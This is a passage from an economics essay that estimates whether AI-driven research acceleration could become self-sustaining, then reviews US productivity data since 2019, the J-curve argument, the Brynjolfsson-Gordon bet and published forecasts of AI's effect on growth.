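They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. In the data, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. When $r$ is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 15 percent, so that 4.5 points roughly double it again.

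The best available figures suggest a productivity gain of less than 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI was making engineers faster at all. In a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

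As Cunningham and his co-authors say, the fourfold figure is probably too high because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. The table compares it with METR's survey of technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The last two columns are calculated with the same 16 points.

| Reported productivity with AI | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop (above 1 is self-sustaining) |
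|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |

Even these figures may overstate the effect on research, because research needs more than researchers' labour. If labour has a weight of one third and computing power two thirds, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

But the 15 percent threshold may be too high. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, and Cunningham and his co-authors also cite an estimate of tenfold. With research inputs still tripling, $r$ would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would exceed. However, research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for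 internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining is therefore plausible but far from certain.

A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. At a strength of 0.56, each 1 percent of growth in software efficiency from other sources leads to another 0.56 percent through better AI, which leads to a further 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. Progress would be more than twice as fast as without the loop, but it would keep growing only as long as companies kept adding researchers or chips.

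The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. It also said its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress because AI can write long programs that achieve little. In tests of AI research ability, AI systems generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often failed at complex debugging.

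That unevenness could produce a short burst of progress instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that stage to 5 units reduces the total from 100 to 55, and cutting it to half a unit reduces it to 50.5. The AI can't quite double the efficiency of the whole process, however good it becomes at the second stage.

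In practice, computing power isn't fixed either. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a compute bottleneck would tie progress to the growth of hardware rather than stop it. Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips, creating another feedback loop. That loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, and it depends on finding investors, electricity and sites. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

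Cunningham and his co-authors think acceleration is at first more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. An AI system can test thousands of changes to a program and keep the ones that make it faster, while new medicines still need slow trials. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time without economic growth accelerating as much.

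## Has AI ended the productivity slowdown?

AI could make ordinary businesses more productive even if it never sets off an explosion in AI research, and American productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector grew by 2.2 percent a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in 2007–2019. The Tribune (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported these figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release. After almost seven years, output per hour is nearly 5 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

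Whether the recent pickup in productivity growth counts as the end of the slowdown depends on the period used for comparison. Productivity is growing at about its average rate since 1947, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at 2.1 percent a year. But it grew faster in 1947–73, at 2.7 percent a year, and in the computer boom of 1995–2004, at 2.8 percent. The pickup has reversed only about half of the fall in growth after that boom.

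### The figures since 2019

Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that it would grow 3.6 percent in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. Output grew at a 3.7 percent rate while hours barely rose. Over the year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

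Quarterly productivity growth varies too much to show the effect of technology. In the business sector, which includes farms, the annualised rate was −1.0 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 5.2 percent in the third, and 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* advises caution about single quarters for this reason, but describes growth since late 2022 as generally firm.

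The bureau will probably raise the 3.6 percent figure. Three weeks after it came out, the Commerce Department revised GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Khaleej Times, *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*, 2026). If nonfarm businesses produced all the extra output and hours worked are not revised, productivity growth would be about 4.8 percent. Even then, average annual growth since 2019 would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points.

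Revisions to hours worked have mattered more. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output through the third quarter of 2025 unchanged. Together with a new figure for the last quarter of 2025, this raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The whole acceleration is only 0.7 percentage points, so one such revision can change its size considerably.

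Manufacturing has contributed little. Its productivity grew by 0.5 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, up from 0.1 percent in the previous business cycle but far below the average of 2.1 percent since 1987.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, after the large swings of the pandemic had passed. ChatGPT came out that November, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. The pandemic had also set off a wave of new businesses and job changes, which can raise productivity by moving workers to better-run firms. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, but he thinks it may be contributing now, since by 2025 AI spending was easily visible in national investment figures.

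The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) estimated trend productivity growth at 2.5 percent, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. It also found that AI adoption was still limited, and that outside the technology industry only a few large firms showed early signs of benefit. So small a group would need very large gains to raise the national figure. For example, if firms benefiting from AI accounted for 5 percent of hours worked, their annual productivity growth would have to rise by 14 percentage points to add 0.7 points to national growth.

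Syverson also looked for AI's effect by comparing sectors. He calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25. He then compared this change with the share of the sector's firms using AI, weighted by employment, in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants used it least. Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger increases, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

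Much of the correlation's weakness comes from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply with little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is statistically risky. The stronger result is also suspect because the later period begins three years before ChatGPT's release. The sectors that use AI most are also those whose staff could most easily work from home after 2020, so any benefit from remote work would look like a benefit from AI.

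### Data centres and busy firms

Data centres can raise labour productivity even if AI brings no gain in total factor productivity (TFP), because they increase capital per hour of work. Business spending on equipment grew at an annualised rate of 21.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years, Khaleej Times reported. If AI investment raises the annual growth rate of the country's capital stock by one percentage point, and capital's share of income is one third, then under growth accounting that investment contributes 0.33 points of labour productivity growth, almost half of the acceleration.

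That calculation assumes that data centres earn a normal return. If they stand idle, output will rise less, and the shortfall will appear as lower TFP growth. So far, any such shortfall has been too small to show. Syverson notes that TFP has followed much the same pattern as labour productivity, which also means that extra capital can't explain the whole acceleration.

TFP can still mislead when firms are unusually busy. A restaurant that serves 10 percent more customers with the same cooks and ovens becomes 10 percent more productive without inventing anything. Economists call this heavier use of workers and equipment a rise in utilisation. John Fernald, one of Byrne's co-authors on mismeasurement, developed a TFP series for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that tries to remove its effect, partly by treating longer hours per employee as a sign that firms are using their equipment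 harder too.

Higher utilisation probably raised productivity growth in 2026, when strong demand was pushing up inflation and output grew much faster than hours. But utilisation can't keep rising. If firms were working their staff and equipment 1 percent harder in late 2026 than in late 2019, that would account for about 0.15 points of annual productivity growth. To explain all 0.7 points, the increase would have to be almost 5 percent. Adjusting for utilisation therefore matters more for judging the last few quarters than for the average since 2019.

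### Why the gains might come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's paradox. Productivity growth had been slow since 1973, even as businesses bought more computers, and it did not pick up until the mid-1990s. People who expect a lot from AI often cite this delay to explain why a powerful technology may at first have little measurable effect.

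The economic historian Paul David described an earlier example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many factories at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and kept the same shafts and belts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, but this required new factories.

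In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani noted that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer both began about 20 years after the main breakthrough, when around half of American businesses had adopted the technology. A similar lag after ChatGPT's release would put an AI boom in the early 2040s. AI may well spread faster, because firms already own computers and can rent the software. But if such a lag explains AI's weak results so far, AI can't also have caused a productivity acceleration that began in 2022.

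Two examples are also a weak basis for a rule, especially when both were chosen because they eventually succeeded. Many technologies that disappointed people at first have continued to do so.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson made the lag argument more precise in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms also have to train workers and redesign how the work gets done. These are investments, since they help firms produce more later, but the national accounts mostly leave them out. If employees spend a year reorganising the company, statisticians count their hours but not what they produced, whereas they would count an office built by the same employees as output.

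Suppose a company's workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, a tenth of them stop making goods to reorganise the company, creating something worth 10 units a year. They then go back to making goods, and the better organisation raises output by 4 percent.

| Stage | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Measured labour productivity | True labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
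| Reorganisation | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 104 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

Measured labour productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by almost 16 percent, while the true figure stays flat and then rises by 4 percent. The dip followed by a rise gives the J-curve its name. Measured TFP also ends up too high, because statisticians don't count the reorganisation as capital and so attribute the extra 4 units to innovation.

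The three economists corrected for the unmeasured investments that accompanied computer hardware and software, and estimated that the level of US TFP in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. Syverson's 2026 essay adds that such understatement can last well over a decade.

The growth that statistics miss depends on how fast unmeasured investment, such as reorganisation and training, is rising. If firms put a constant 5 percent of their output into it every year, measured labour productivity is always about 5 percent too low but grows at the right rate. To hide a percentage point of growth each year, unmeasured investment has to keep rising by about 1 percent of output a year. In a $30 trillion economy, that means spending $300 billion more than the starting level in the first year, $600 billion more in the second, and $1.5 trillion more by the fifth. AI could plausibly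 hide some growth this way for a few years, but hiding a large amount for a decade would require very heavy spending.

National productivity figures can't refute the J-curve theory by themselves, because it allows for both a period of slow growth and a later rise. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth alongside wide adoption would not show that AI was having no effect. Evidence from individual firms would be a better test. If companies that use AI are spending little staff time on training and reorganisation, there isn't enough hidden investment to explain a dip. The earliest adopters should also be the first to recover. If they were no more productive than similar companies 15 years after adopting AI, the J-curve would be a poor explanation for AI's weak results.

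### Brynjolfsson's claim of February 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the dip was ending and that the American economy had begun to benefit from its investment in AI. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Employment had turned out lower than first reported, while output appeared to be growing strongly, so each hour of work must have produced more.

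The Bureau of Labor Statistics' March revision confirmed that he was right about hours. But his estimate also relied on early signs of strong output growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, when business output grew at an annualised rate of only 1.5 percent. The bureau now puts business-sector productivity growth at 2.2 percent for 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, so growth slowed in the year when AI's benefits were supposed to appear. Annual figures vary for many reasons, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI wasn't helping, but it does make the 2025 figure look much less remarkable.

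His reading of the J-curve is also questionable. Measured productivity should recover when firms stop increasing their unmeasured investment, yet spending on AI was still rising rapidly in 2026. He could answer that a few technology companies build most of the data centres, and that other firms may already have finished much of their reorganisation. But AI adoption is still limited, so most of those other firms seem unlikely to have got that far.

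### The bet with Gordon

Brynjolfsson wins his bet with Gordon if productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Counting from the end of 2019, productivity has to rise by a factor of $1.018^{10}$, or about 19.5 percent. At 2.2 percent a year it had already risen by about 15.8 percent by the third quarter of 2026, so the growth still needed is

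$$\frac{1.018^{10}}{1.022^{6.75}} - 1 \approx 3.2\%$$

That is about 1.0 percent a year over the remaining three and a quarter years, though the bureau rounds its figures, so the true number could be from 0.9 to 1.1. Brynjolfsson would now lose only if growth fell well below the 1.5 percent rate of 2007–2019, or if the bureau revised its past figures sharply down.

Winning would be weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity. If productivity growth fell back to 1.5 percent now and stayed there, the average for the decade would still be about 2.0 percent. Much of his lead also dates from before people used AI widely. The bureau's figures and Syverson's together imply that productivity grew by roughly 2 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2022, already above the threshold several months before ChatGPT came out.

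More importantly, productivity growth is already above Gordon's forecast of about 1.3 percent a year. If it stays near 2.2 percent, his forecast will have been too low, whether the cause was AI, new businesses or something else.

### Forecasts from 0.07 points to explosive growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how much work AI will take over. For modest changes, economists can estimate the gain in TFP by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost it saves on them.

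Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could help with about 20 percent of work tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use it in 23 percent of those within ten years. In these tasks it would save 27 percent of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half of all costs:

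$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.53 \approx 0.0066$$

TFP would therefore be about 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The 27 percent saving comes from early experiments with AI in customer service and writing, and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu left out any gains from AI speeding up scientific research, and his figures are for the AI systems of around 2023. The formula is sound, but a better AI system could change every number in it except labour's share. If firms used AI in half of all tasks and saved half of the labour costs, the same formula would give a TFP gain of about 13 percent over the decade.

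Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) shows how sensitive Acemoglu's result is to the estimates used. Putting other published estimates into his formula gave between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Briggs and Kodnani had forecast that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years, assuming that it would eventually automate about a quarter of American work and that displaced workers would find other jobs.

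Forecasts of explosive growth use a different calculation. After reviewing the arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered growth of around 30 percent a year plausible if AI could replace people in most kinds of work, though they were far from certain. Growing output would then pay for more machines, creating the feedback loop described earlier. Acemoglu's formula has no such loop because people would still do nearly all the work.

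| Forecast | What it assumes about AI | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Used in about 5 percent of tasks within a decade | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that are still hard to automate limit the total | 0.3 (output, to 2040) |
| Cowen | People and institutions adopt it slowly | 0.5 (output) |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's method with a range of other estimates | 0.68 (TFP, median) |
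| Briggs and Kodnani | Automates a quarter of work, and displaced workers find new jobs | 1.5 (labour productivity) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Replaces people in most work, and the proceeds pay for more machines | More than 20 (output) |

The recent acceleration is a problem for Acemoglu's forecast if AI caused even part of it. An extra 0.7 points a year adds up to about 2.8 percent over the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If a quarter of that came from AI raising TFP, AI would already have produced the gain he expected to take a decade. Nobody can yet measure AI's share well enough to tell whether this has happened.

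Growth of 2.2 percent is almost no evidence for or against the explosive forecasts, because they predict little change until machines can do most of the work. A better early sign would be a rise in capital's share of income, one of Nordhaus's tests. The Tribune reported that labour's share of nonfarm business output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which the bureau described as the lowest since its records began in 1947. The models predict a fall in labour's share, but higher profit margins can cause one without automation. At nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose by 17.8 percent in the year to mid-2026, much too fast for automation to be the likely explanation.
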